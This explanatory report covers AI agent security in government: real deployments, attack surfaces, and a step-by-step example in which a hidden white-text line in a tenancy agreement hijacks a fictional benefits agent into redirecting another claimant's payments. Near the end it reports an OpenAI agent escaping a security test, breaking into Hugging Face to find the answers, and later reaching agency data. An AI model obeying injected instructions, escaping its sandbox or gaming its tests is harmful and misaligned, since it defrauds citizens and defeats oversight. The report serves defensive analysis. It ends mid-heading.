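# Security of AI agents in government: prompt injection, trust between agents, and monitoring at machine speed

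## What government AI agents are and what they can reach

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, with little or no human input between steps. Public bodies began using agents in 2025 and 2026, mostly for summaries and searches, then for tax review and purchasing. In Ukraine, agents also handle official records that citizens can order from their phones. Agent security is a new field that borrows much of its vocabulary from older computer security. The main risks are that text in a document can hijack the agent reading it, that one agent can trust another without good reason, and that a harmful action can be complete before any official reviews it.

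The damage an attack can do depends on which records the agent can read, which it can change, and whether someone has to approve its actions first. A hijacked agent with no access to records or other systems is a nuisance, but one with access to the payments system can empty an account.

### How an agent works

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. On its own it cannot look up a tax file or send a letter. To make an agent, a developer wraps ordinary software around the model and gives that software permission to do things on other systems.

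Suppose a taxpayer writes to say that she has moved. The software gives the model the operator's standing instructions, her letter and a list of available tools. The model answers with a request in a fixed format, say to search the taxpayer register for her name and date of birth. The software recognises the format, runs the search and adds the result to the text. The model then reads the whole text again, including the result, and requests a change to the address on the record. The loop ends when the model writes a closing message instead of a request, or after a set number of steps.

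A tool call is one action by an agent on another system, such as a database query, an email or a payment order. The change of address took two tool calls. The context window is all the text the model reads at one step, including its instructions, the documents and the tool results. The model receives this as a single run of text, with nothing separating the operator's instructions from the taxpayer's letter. This makes prompt injection possible, in which text makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's.

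A context window has a limited size, and each new job starts with a fresh one. Many agents therefore have a memory, a store of notes that the software saves and loads on later jobs. If a false statement from a letter the agent read on Monday is saved in those notes, it can still affect the agent's work on Thursday. In some systems, a main agent starts sub-agents, gives each one part of the task and its own context window, and reads what they produce.

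In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, six cyber security agencies from five countries describe an agent as a combination of a model, tools, outside data sources, memory and planning. They say agents differ from earlier language-model systems partly because agents can pursue objectives that nobody has fully specified. For example, an operator can ask for less downtime on a server without specifying the steps. This makes agents useful, but it also causes a good part of the security problem, because nobody can write down beforehand everything the agent will do.

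### Identity, permission and least privilege

Before a tool call takes effect, the receiving system should establish which person or program is making the request (authentication) and decide whether that person or program may do this particular thing (authorisation). For example, an official who shows a staff card at the door has authenticated herself, but whether the card also opens the archive is a matter of authorisation.

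Agents authenticate with secret keys or tokens, which are strings of characters that the software attaches to its requests. A register that checks only the key cannot distinguish the agent from an attacker who has stolen the key. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that attackers can steal keys and tokens that an organisation never changes, shares among several agents or protects poorly.

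Least privilege is the rule that a user or program gets only the access its present task needs. An agent changing a taxpayer's address needs to find that taxpayer's record and write to one field of it. It does not need access to anyone else's record, or to this one after the change is made. The six agencies give the example of a calendar bot that breaks the rule because it can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

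The rule is hard to apply when an agent chooses its own steps. A developer can list what a payroll program will access, because the program does the same thing every month. An agent that investigates fraud may need the company register in one case and customs data in the next, and nobody knows which until the agent has read the file. The operator can grant in advance all the access any case might require, but that more or less abandons the rule. Or the operator can grant access piece by piece during the job, but then another system has to judge each request. The six agencies lean towards the second option. They warn against checking permissions only at start-up, because an attacker can then use a permission the agent no longer needs.

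### Advising and acting

Officials often reassure the public that an agent only supports staff, but no one can test that claim without a definition. An agent advises if all its output goes to a person and nothing outside its own workspace changes until that person does something. An agent acts if at least one of its tool calls changes a record, sends a message or moves money without a person approving that step.

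Some designs are hard to classify as either advising or acting. A tool that sorts incoming post acts, because no official approves the queue it chooses, and a letter in the wrong queue can miss an appeal deadline. Most people would still call the tool clerical, since it decides nobody's case. An agent that summarises a taxpayer's correspondence for an official only advises, but if the official reads the summary and never opens the letters, the agent has in effect chosen the evidence.

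An agent that can read a confidential register and search the web can leak the register, even if its access is read-only. A web search changes no government record, but it sends the search terms to an outside server, and those terms can include a citizen's name and income.

### The United Arab Emirates: a target of half the government

The United Arab Emirates has made the broadest commitment. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced a two-year target for agentic AI. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) gives the target as 50% of government sectors, services and processes. This wording would let a ministry count a service as transformed whether an agent runs it from end to end or the staff who run it have a new assistant.

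The government's actual launch is much smaller. At a retreat in May it presented its first four agents, for procurement, tax auditing, customer service and technical support. According to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat*, the procurement agent supports purchasing teams, the tax agent improves data verification and review, and the customer service agent finds information for staff who deal with the public. The technical support agent "manages IT services" and assists technical teams, and it is the only one of the four that seems to be described as taking actions itself. The tax agent presumably needs tax records and the procurement agent purchasing files, but the Media Office did not list the databases the agents read, say whether any of them can place an order or alter an assessment, or name the official who signs off.

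More agents were due to follow quickly. *UAE Brings Together 50 Federal Entities to Advance Agentic AI in Government*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes a 90-day cycle in which each of 50 federal bodies had to launch at least one agentic service or operation. Finance, procurement and internal audit were among the areas under study. Officials weighed the candidates by transaction volume, effect on beneficiaries, process maturity and data readiness. These are sensible criteria for finding where an agent would save the most work, but they favour the busiest processes and don't measure how hard a mistake would be to undo.

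In late November the Cabinet approved a strategy for agentic AI and a shared platform, FedAI. Gokulan reports that the strategy aims to train 80,000 federal employees, cut the time government operations take by at least half, and run at least 90% of agentic models and systems inside secure government infrastructure. Seventeen companies have joined as partners, including Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud. Faisal (2026) explains in *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* that FedAI exists so that ministries don't each have to build an isolated system. Sharing a platform lets one team repair a flaw for every ministry at once, but until it does, every ministry on the platform may have the flaw.

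The programme will have its widest reach through Mira, a personal assistant for citizens and residents that the government unveiled in November. Saseendran (2026), in *UAE launches mira, AI assistant for government services; available from March 2027*, reports that it will begin with services such as residency, identity documents, passport renewals and healthcare, and that the government wants every service on it by the end of 2027. Mira will draw on information that government bodies already hold, and will prepare and present documents for the customer. If the plan holds, a single assistant will be able to read registers that separate institutions now keep.

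### The US Internal Revenue Service: case files and suspect letters

The American tax agency, the IRS, has moved more cautiously, and outsiders know more about the limits it works within. In November 2025 it began to roll out Agentforce, Salesforce's software for building agents. Axios' *IRS deploys AI agents* reported that three offices would use it: the Office of Chief Counsel, which houses the agency's lawyers, the Taxpayer Advocate, which helps people who have problems with the agency, and the Office of Appeals. The agents search and summarise case files so that staff can close cases faster. Paul Tatum, a Salesforce executive, told Axios that the agents are not allowed to make final decisions or pay out funds.

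This is about as clear as any statement of a government agent's limits, but it comes from the vendor, and Tatum did not explain how the limits work. The ban on payments may be only a sentence in the agent's instructions, in which case it holds only as long as the model follows them. It is authorisation in the strict sense only if the payment system refuses the agent's key, which would block payments whatever the model produces.

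Sign-off also requires enough staff. The IRS workforce fell from 100,000 to about 75,000 in 2025, by Axios' figures. More than 4,000 hires in 2026 left the total much the same, according to Heckman (2026), in *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*. An agent that summarises files reduces the workload, but it also makes it tempting for tired staff to accept the summary without checking it.

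The Treasury's inventory of its AI projects contained 61 entries for the IRS, and FedScoop's *IRS ramps up AI use amid staff cuts, Treasury inventory shows* identified two as agentic. Neither was in service yet. One would check the code that configures the agency's cloud systems and report findings for employees to review. The other would decide where to send scanned post from taxpayers, which makes it a real example of the clerical tool that acts. Agentforce was not one of them, although its roll-out had already begun. The Treasury may have listed it under another description, but either way, official lists are an unreliable guide to how many agents a department runs.

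The newest project deals with suspected fraud. Machine-learning models at the IRS already flag odd tax returns, and the agency then writes to the taxpayer. *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* (Bracken, 2026) describes a pilot in which an agent would read the taxpayer's reply, summarise it, build the case and pass it to an employee for the decision. Jim Clifford, who is in charge of return integrity, gave no date for deployment but expects the tool to spread to other parts of the agency if it succeeds.

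Under the definition above, this agent advises. The letters it reads are a problem because some come from fraudsters, and the pilot would let them put text of their choosing into the agent's context window. Clifford told Bracken that fraudsters make roughly a billion attempts a month to get at information they have no right to.

### Ukraine's Diia: an agent that acts for the citizen

Ukraine has gone further than the IRS towards AI that takes actions. Diia is the state's mobile app and web portal for public services, and press coverage tends to confuse its two AI features. The agent in the mobile app launched on 14 May 2026 with three functions: residence records for adults, residence records for children, and payment of traffic fines. The digital ministry says that 3 million citizens used it in the first month. EconoTimes' *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First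 Month* (2026) repeats that figure without an independent check.

The agent needs access to residence data and details of fines. It produces an official record or settles a debt, and EconoTimes describes no step at which an official approves either action. The citizen who made the request is the natural person to approve it. These actions carry comparatively little risk because the money goes from the citizen to the state, the sums are those of traffic fines, and the person with the most reason to notice a mistake is the one using the agent on a phone.

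The assistant on the web portal is older and does less. Between the autumn of 2025 and June 2026, more than 350,000 people sent it 2 million messages, or fewer than six each on average. Roman Kyslyi, the ministry's chief AI officer, calls it a personal agent in *Епоха AI-агентів*, a РБК-Україна column on governments and AI agents, but describes it as answering questions and leading people to the right service. It has some access to personal data. The news report *Голосовой помощник в Дія.AI* lists looking up the user's own registration as a sole trader among the assistant's functions.

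Under a plan from August 2026, the ministry wants Diia to suggest programmes and payments to people who qualify for them, based on facts already in state registers, such as student status or membership of a group entitled to benefits. It hopes to launch the first such service by the end of 2026, according to InternetUA's *"Дія" почне сама пропонувати потрібні державні послуги для громадян* (2026). At present, Diia reads a citizen's record when that person makes a request. To make suggestions, it would have to check the records of people who have requested nothing, so it would need broader access to the registers.

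### US defence: half a million custom agents

The largest numbers come from the American military, and they need the most careful interpretation. GenAI.mil, a portal that gives defence staff access to commercial language models, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and a potential audience of more than 3 million people. It added versions of ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026. All three are cleared for sensitive but unclassified data, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*. Use grew quickly, as Graham (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

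Staff can also build their own agents on the portal. *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a Defense One publication sponsored by Google, reports that staff made over 40,000 in the first week that Google's design tool was available and have since deployed more than half a million. These figures come from a vendor, and would amount to about one agent for every six people with access to the portal.

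It is unclear how many of the half million user-built tools are agents in the sense used here. One of the repeatable jobs Vincent mentions for the new ChatGPT service is filling in travel forms. A saved set of instructions that drafts a form for its owner to check is closer to a template than to an agent, and it becomes an agent when it can submit the form itself. Kyslyi's column also uses the term loosely. It cites Singapore's Pair Chat, which some 80% of the country's 150,000 civil servants use, as an example of agents in government, though the name suggests a chat tool. Headline counts of government agents are probably much higher than the number that can change anything. Still, with half a million tools, it would be surprising if any central office knew what each of them can reach.

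The stakes are much higher for a military planning tool that Tucker (2026) covered in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*. The tool gives advice, and a commander still has to choose among the options. But if the options arrive in seconds and must be used quickly, the commander has less time to question them.

### The United Kingdom: contracts and plans

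Britain has large plans for AI in government, but has mostly not carried them out yet. In October 2026 the tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs, signed an agreement with Salesforce for up to 15 years and up to £2 billion. *Salesforce Selected by HMRC to Modernise Tax Services for UK Citizens* (Daly, 2026) gives the company's account of the project. Older systems will merge into one platform, and tax staff will get a full view of each taxpayer's dealings, along with automated workflows and AI-assisted tools. Because the tools are for employees, the plan suggests AI that advises staff, though automated workflows could also take actions. Either way, an agent on the platform could read everything in the full view of each taxpayer unless its access were restricted.

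The Cabinet Office's *Government's top AI engineers to help Liverpool's young people into work* (2026) announced in November that the central government's own engineers would build more modest tools, which will guide young people in the Liverpool area towards work, apprenticeships and training. A bad answer would waste a young person's time and perhaps lose them an opportunity, but it would not by itself change a public record.

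### The benefits office

None of these governments has publicly described an agent that pays out public money without a person approving the payment. Removing that approval would be a small technical step, and it would bring together most of the security problems, so a complete example is useful. The benefits office described next and all its numbers are fictional.

The office receives 40,000 claims a day and handles them with three agents. The intake agent reads letters and whatever people attach to them, such as payslips, tenancy agreements and doctors' notes. It makes three tool calls per claim, to fetch the documents, find the claimant's file and save the relevant facts there. It cannot query a state register or order a payment.

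The records agent picks up the case file and makes seven calls. Six query the registers of population, income, employment, housing, existing benefits and bank accounts, and the seventh writes the claimant's entitlement into the case file. The agent can read the registers but cannot alter them. The payment agent then makes two calls, one to order the payment and one to send the claimant a notice. It can read only the case file.

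Each agent has its own key, and the assigned permissions follow the principle of least privilege fairly well. The agent that reads strangers' letters cannot make payments, which are handled by a separate agent that never opens letters. But the payment agent acts on the case file, and everything in that file came from a letter, a register or another agent.

Officials handle the claims that an agent refers to them. In the office's basic form, all other payments go out without an official's prior approval. At twelve tool calls per claim, the three agents make 480,000 calls a day, or between five and six per second around the clock.

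## Which risks are specific to government

An agent's attack surface is the set of points where someone other than its operator can influence what it does. *Risky-Bench* (2026), a safety test for agents, adds that each point depends on an assumption about what the attacker can already access. For example, anyone can post a letter to the benefits office, but to change a supplier's software, an attacker has to break into the supplier or work there.

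### The benefits office's attack surface

The office has seven entry points.

| Entry point | Who can put text there | Which agent reads it first |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | Anyone | Intake agent |
| Web forms | Anyone who can open the website | Intake agent |
| Email | Anyone, including someone using a stolen account | Intake agent |
| Attachments | The claimant, or the employer, landlord or doctor who wrote the document | Intake agent |
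| Other agencies' records | Staff at those agencies, and the people and firms who supply the details | Records agent |
| Suppliers' tools | The supplier, or anyone who breaks into its systems | Whichever agent uses the tool |
| Shared memory (the case file) | The intake and records agents, and officials | Records and payment agents |

Web forms are the easiest of these to restrict. A date-of-birth field can reject everything except a date, but the field where claimants describe their circumstances has to accept any text. Email is even harder to restrict because a message can include a long quoted thread that other people wrote.

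Claimants often attach documents they did not write. A landlord drafts the tenancy agreement and a payroll firm produces the payslip, so an honest claimant can deliver an attacker's text without knowing it. *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) treats people who write such text as a separate class of attacker, because they may never use the agent.

Other agencies' records can also carry injected instructions, even though they come from the state, because registers consist largely of information that people submitted. Suppose a business owner registers a trading name that contains an instruction to AI agents. Months later, the records agent looks up one of her employees and reads the instruction, which never passed through the intake agent. Dehghantanha and Homayoun place the results of all tool calls outside the trusted core of an agent system, and a register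 query is a tool call.

The model also reads the descriptions that come with suppliers' tools to learn what each tool does. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) warns that any part of a tool's specification can influence the agent, and recommends checking it continuously rather than once at installation. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, cites one measure of the problem in *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). A security firm found 824 malicious add-ons among roughly 10,700 on ClawHub, an open marketplace for agent skills. A benefits office would be unwise to use add-ons from ClawHub, and it may not know whether its suppliers do.

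Shared memory is dangerous because it hides where a statement came from. Once text from several sources is in one context window, a model cannot reliably tell which source supplied what, according to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026). If the intake agent saves a claimant's rent in the case file, the payment agent cannot tell whether the figure came from the housing register or the claimant's own letter unless the software stores the source separately.

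This map of entry points would look much the same for a bank that takes loan applications, so it does not alone show that government agents face a distinct risk. The argument that they do has five premises. For each one, the test is whether a private organisation could have the same feature without relying on state power. If it could, government differs from private organisations only in degree on that point.

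### Premise 1: an office must accept submissions from anyone

Most security advice for agents assumes a trusted user. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that developers generally trust the operator's instructions and the user's request, and distrust what tools return. The benefits office can't trust the user in this way, because the claimant whose request starts the job may also be the attacker.

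FDD points out that an attacker using prompt injection needs no access to government systems, because an instruction in an outside document or email is enough. A government office cannot avoid this risk by choosing who writes to it. *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan, 2026) lists universal service among the constraints on public bodies, whose AI has to serve all citizens equitably even where a business would narrow its market. An office that accepted only web forms with fixed fields would be safer, but it would shut out people who can only write letters.

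The duty to deal with everyone is broader in government but not unique to it. Banks and hospitals also read documents from strangers. A bank has more control than the benefits office because it can turn an applicant away, close an account or insist on its own app. But an emergency department has to treat whoever arrives, and private utilities often have a legal duty to supply.

Another objection is that human clerks can be tricked too. They accept forged payslips, and attackers now have better ways to deceive them. Security Affairs' *Google: state-backed hackers exploit Gemini AI for cyber recon and attacks* describes attackers who hold realistic conversations over several steps to win a person's trust before sending malware. This is a fair point about any single claim, but a trick is easier to repeat against an agent. A forger who has fooled one clerk must start again with the next, who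 may be more suspicious. The same intake agent reads every claim, so a wording that works once will probably work again until somebody changes the system. A bank that replaced its clerks with an agent would have the same problem, so it is not specific to government.

### Premise 2: citizens cannot withhold their data or take it elsewhere

Unlike bank customers, taxpayers and benefit claimants can't switch to another provider if they distrust an agency's security. Taxpayers still have to file returns, and claimants who won't disclose their income get no benefit. Experts quoted in Science News' *The U.S. government wants to go 'all in' on AI* warn that running AI tools on the sensitive data the US government collects could expose that data to leaks or hacks.

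Agents add to the risk by joining records that different institutions used to keep apart. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a classification of the risks of giving software its own identities, calls this multi-system data aggregation. Each institution grants the agent access for its own reasons, and the agent then combines the records in a way none of them foresaw. In the benefits office, the housing register's managers agreed to a query about housing, and the employment register's managers agreed to one about work. The case file now holds a person's address, employer, income and bank account, so an attacker who reaches it doesn't need to break into six registers.

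Shared data can also lose the record of where it came from and what use the citizen agreed to. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) includes this among the risks a government department has to address.

Credit reference agencies, which are private companies in many countries, are the best counterexample to the claim that joining data is a risk specific to government. They combine records about people who never chose to be their customers, so government data joining differs only in degree. Compulsion is specific to government, because only the state can penalise someone for refusing to hand over the information.

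Keeping the agents on a closed network, as the Emirates plans to do with most of its own, would stop leaks through web searches. But the government would still have to receive letters and send notices. An attacker who controls what goes into the case file might get one claimant's details into another claimant's notice without anything crossing the open internet.

### Premise 3: the agent's acts carry legal force or move public money

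A public office can impose a decision on someone without their consent. Blycha and colleagues give the example of an agent that raises a debt, refuses a benefit or cancels a licence on grounds the law does not support. They have designed a legal register of agents that they want governments to adopt, so they have an interest in the problem looking large. But the failures they cite are real. Australia's Robodebt scheme raised debts against welfare recipients by averaging their income automatically, and a Royal Commission found the method unlawful. Michigan's unemployment system wrongly accused claimants of fraud between 2013 and 2015, which led to a $20 million settlement in 2022.

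These failures came from bad design, not from attacks, and they predate language-model agents. They matter here because an attacker who could steer such a system could choose whom it harms. For example, an attacker might forge a letter in a neighbour's name and get an agent to record that the neighbour has found work, which would stop his benefit. The neighbour would then have to prove to the office that its file was wrong.

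It is uncertain whether an agent's output has legal force. Blycha and colleagues cite *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), in which most of the judges on an Australian appeal court found that a computer-generated letter recorded no decision. The majority reasoned that a decision requires an authorised officer to reach a conclusion. On that reasoning, a refusal that no official adopted may not be a decision. This would help an office disown what a hijacked agent produced, but it would also leave honest claimants unsure whether their award letters have legal force.

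Private agents can also bind their owners. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Banks also move large sums, and can use the same payment controls as a benefits office, such as a second approval. The source of the money matters politically but makes little difference to the security problem. But private organisations lack the power to impose a debt or take away a licence without the other person's consent.

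### Premise 4: shared platforms spread one flaw across many agencies

The strongest version of this premise, Salahuddin and colleagues' claim that a breach at a vendor is a breach of every government client on its platform, goes too far as a general rule. An attacker who gets into one client's data still has to get into the others', and a well-built platform keeps them separate. Salahuddin and colleagues base their analysis on published literature and official frameworks, and they leave testing it to later research.

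A flaw in the agents themselves can affect many ministries, even if each keeps its data separate. If 50 ministries build their intake agents from the same model and template, an attacker can send the same letter to each of them, and a letter that hijacks one agent will probably work on many of the others.

Repairs can also stall while the agencies work out who is responsible. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025) observes that the parts of an agent system often belong to different organisational units, which makes it hard to assign responsibility. Blycha and colleagues describe the worst case, in which agents from two agencies and a contractor work on one service and nobody can trace a loss to any of them. Salahuddin and colleagues also list fixed procurement cycles and civil service staffing rules as constraints, and these can slow the response further.

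Still, banks and hospitals also rent from big cloud companies, and a flaw in a popular product reaches them in the same way. Governments even have an advantage, because they can refuse to buy anything that has not passed a security review. How much this helps depends on the reviewers. *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) reports that cloud providers pay the assessors who check them for the US government. The small federal office meant to ensure the security of cloud services was also an early target of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting drive.

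FedRAMP, the federal programme that authorises cloud services, now expects more from vendors. MeriTalk reported that its director, Pete Waterman, warned in July 2026 that companies unable to respond to AI-driven threats at machine speed should not sell to the government. A certificate can show that a vendor separates its clients' data properly, but it is little evidence of how an agent will behave when it reads a letter containing malicious instructions. If so, government differs from a large private industry only in degree, and possibly only slightly.

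### Premise 5: hostile states are among the attackers

Foreign states are well known to attack governments. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), the intelligence agency that includes the Australian Cyber Security Centre, called state-sponsored attackers a serious and growing threat in its 2024–25 report. FDD cites BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that Chinese state hackers built for widely used business infrastructure and that long went unnoticed. It argues that a government running key operations through agents has in effect built command-and-control infrastructure, which Chinese military doctrine treats as a target. FDD is hawkish on China, and its argument is an inference from doctrine and past conduct.

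The evidence that states are interested in agents is more mixed, because most of it concerns using agents to carry out attacks. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-backed group had used its coding tool to launch automated attacks on roughly 30 organisations and government agencies, according to FedScoop's *Agencies face big risks in 2026 with AI browsers*. Google's researchers saw another Chinese group, APT31, use AI to automate its analysis of software weaknesses and draft test plans against American targets, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*. In both cases the attackers ran the AI themselves rather than hijacking a government's agent.

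Google's reports are the best evidence against the premise, at least up to early 2026. TechNadu's *State-Backed Hackers Use Gemini AI for Cyberattacks Aimed at Cyber Espionage* quotes the company as saying it had observed no direct attacks by state-level hacking groups on frontier models or generative AI products.

In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described the software around AI models as a primary target for exploitation. In September, Google named state espionage groups among those increasingly targeting proprietary AI research and models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*. Stealing a model is a different crime from getting a false claim past a benefits agent, but the groups that steal models are learning how these systems work.

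States target more than public bodies. The Australian Signals Directorate lists critical infrastructure and businesses alongside governments as targets, and Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) warns of growing risks to utilities, financial firms and hospitals. A tax register or a list of officials' home addresses probably attracts more espionage than a bank's customer file, but this too is a difference of degree. The benefits office is likely to face ordinary fraud more often than espionage.

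### Old systems and contractors

Some specialists would respond to all five premises that agencies face more serious problems. Their warnings followed an accident in July 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped from an internal security test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the test's answers. In Nextgov/FCW's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (August 2026), former officials and security executives said the same thing could probably happen to a federal agency. They pointed to ageing networks, poorly separated systems and a heavy reliance on contractors.

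Leslie Nielsen of Mimecast, a security company, said that even if a contractor keeps its federal and commercial systems apart, the same employees often use both, so an attacker who gets into one may reach the other. Bob Costello, a former chief information officer of the US cyber security agency CISA, thought an incident could begin with an authorised security test that went wrong. Ellen Boehm of the security company Keyfactor put the odds of a comparable federal incident at seven in ten. That figure has no stated method or time limit, and several interviewees sell security products, so it is best read as a strong opinion.

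Events soon gave the warnings some support. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had reached data at two US agencies and tried to hack a third's website (DiMolfetta, 2026, *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*). The FBI then removed an Accenture contractor for failing to install a security patch, a long-familiar kind of security failure. The resulting intrusion may have exposed sensitive information about employees (DiMolfetta, 2026, *FBI removes Accenture contractor after missed security patch led to breach*).

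The objection is right that an agency with unpatched servers should patch them before it worries about prompt injection. But most of these warnings concern outside intruders, which an agency would face even if it ran no agents. Old systems also make a hijacked agent more dangerous. If the housing register accepts any query that comes with a valid key, the only limit on what the records agent can look up is its own behaviour. Duncan Greatwood of Xage Security told Nextgov/FCW that agencies should not rely on telling an agent what it may not do, and need separate controls that stop it.

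The clearest dissent comes from the same interviews, in which David Weston, who is in charge of agent security at Microsoft, cautioned against treating the federal government as a fundamentally different kind of target, since everyone has to follow the same basic practices.

### Public power, not the public sector

Weston is right about the methods of attack. Hijacking a benefits agent takes the same techniques as hijacking a bank's, and FDD concedes that none of the threats it describes is new with agents. It sees scale as the difference in government. By the test set out above, open correspondence, shared platforms, hostile states, the joining of records and the movement of money are all differences of degree. The only features unique to government are its powers to compel people to hand over their data and to bind them without their consent.

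Both features come from the use of public power, which some public bodies don't exercise and some private contractors do. A town's swimming pool can run a booking agent that compels nobody and decides nothing of consequence, so the agent carries the same risks as one at a private gym. When a company assesses benefit claims under contract, its agent works with data that claimants had to supply, and its output can stop their income. The contractor's agent therefore needs stricter treatment than the pool's.

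The difference between government and business matters most after an attack has succeeded. A bank can refund a customer, and the customer can switch banks. A claimant whose benefit has wrongly stopped may have no money for rent that week, and only the office whose agent made the mistake can correct it. A benefits office therefore needs a quick way to restore payments and correct the file, as well as defences against letters that carry malicious instructions.

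## Prompt injection: how a document can give an agent orders

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. The term dates from 2022, when Perez and Ribeiro described two uses: giving a model a new goal and getting it to reveal its hidden instructions. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues showed that an attacker does not need to talk to the model. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of a later attack, reports that Greshake's team hid text on a web page, and a chatbot that read the page stopped following its operator's rules. OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software risks, now ranks prompt injection first among the threats to applications built on language models.

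### Why a model has no firm boundary between instructions and data

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculates from all the tokens so far which one is likely to come next. It adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation. It writes a request for a tool call in the same way as it writes a sentence in a letter.

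An ordinary language model does not mark which tokens are orders and which are information. *ASIDE* (2025), which proposes a change to how models are built, points out that a word gets the same embedding in an instruction as in a document. The word "pay" enters the model as the same numbers whether it comes from the office's rule book or a stranger's letter. Only its position and the words around it suggest which source it came from.

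Developers put markers around the operator's instructions and train the model on examples in which it ignores commands inside documents. This makes the model less likely to obey a document, but its output still depends on which token is most probable, so an unusual wording or a command that looks like part of the job can make it obey. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) identified only as David C, argues that these methods lay the ideas of "instruction" and "data" over a technology that has neither.

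In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) tested how two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, handled hidden text in a document. He gave them an algebra quiz as a PDF and asked for worked answers. One version contained an extra problem that was invisible on the page but readable by text-extraction software. Both assistants recognised that something about the document was peculiar, but solved the extra problem anyway. The problem was harmless and looked like the rest of the quiz, so the result is weak evidence about dangerous orders. It is still a reason not to rely on a model noticing hidden text as a safeguard, because noticing something peculiar did not stop either assistant.

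### A hidden line in a tenancy agreement

Suppose a fraudster claims housing support from the benefits office and attaches a tenancy agreement. The fraudster has hidden a line meant for the software between two clauses, in white type on a white page. The line gives another claimant's name and a new bank account number, and presents the change of account as part of the same case.

1. The intake agent fetches the documents. Ordinary software extracts the text from the PDF and adds it to the context window. The extractor ignores the colour of the type, so the hidden line looks like any other clause.
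2. The model calculates what should come next. Without the hidden line, the likeliest continuation is a request for the fraudster's own file. With it, a request for the victim's file may become likelier.
3. The software around the model checks that the request has the right format and a valid key. The request passes, because the intake agent has to be able to open any claimant's file.
4. The agent saves the new account number in the victim's file. This is the harmful tool call, and it looks much like the 40,000 others that save facts to a file each day.
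5. The payment agent reads the file and sends the victim's next payment to the fraudster, unless the records agent has compared the number with the register of bank accounts.

No agent has exceeded its permissions, so least privilege alone would not have stopped the theft.

Text extractors in the first step can pass hidden instructions to the model. For *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) built a fake council web page about bin collections and put six instructions for AI assistants in it. The extractor dropped two, one in a comment in the page's code and one in an image description. The other four reached the model as ordinary text, including one in white type and one in an element a single pixel wide. A resident would have read that the service cost £52 a year, while the model also received an instruction to call it free.

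An official who opened the tenancy agreement to check the agent's work would see nothing wrong with it. But the attacker may not need to hide the line, because in the basic version of the office, officials see only the claims that an agent refers to them.

### What separates prompt injection from other attacks

Prompt injection is direct when the attacker gives the model instructions as its user, and indirect when the instructions are in material the agent reads for its task. People often confuse both with three other problems.

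| Attack | What the attacker does | Example in a benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | Types instructions to the agent as its user | A claimant tells the office's chat assistant to set aside its rules and show a neighbour's file |
| Indirect prompt injection | Puts instructions in material the agent reads | A tenancy agreement contains a hidden line |
| Jailbreaking | Gets a model to drop limits that its developer trained into it | An employee uses role-play to make the model explain how to forge a passport |
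| Data poisoning | Corrupts the data that a developer trains a model on | A supplier's employee plants false examples so that the model favours certain landlords |
| Ordinary fraud | Lies about the facts | A claimant sends a forged payslip |

Definitions of prompt injection vary. Reddy and Gujral include the "DAN" prompt, a role-play that got ChatGPT past its content filters. Under the definitions here it is a jailbreak, because it targeted the developer's limits and there was no operator's task to hijack. One attack can use both techniques, for instance when a hidden instruction has to overcome the model's safety training before the agent will act on it.

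"Poisoning" also has two meanings. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners use the term for corrupted training data, but other writers use it for false notes that an injection leaves in an agent's memory. An office can delete a false note from a case file, but a poisoned model may need retraining.

SearchLeak, a flaw Microsoft has since patched, is hard to classify as direct or indirect prompt injection. An employee who clicked on a malicious link would send the attacker's text to Microsoft's assistant as a prompt, according to eSecurity Planet's *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The injection was direct in that the text arrived as the user's own request, but the user had not written it and was the victim. A rule of trusting whatever the user enters would therefore have failed.

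One way to tell fraud from injection is to ask whether the agent's action would be right if everything in the document were true. If the forged payslip were genuine, the higher benefit would be correct, so the agent has done its job and the office needs better ways to check facts. But no fact about a tenancy would justify changing a stranger's bank account. That attack succeeds because the document changed the agent's task, so checking the rent against the housing register would not prevent it.

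### A letter that makes a legitimate request

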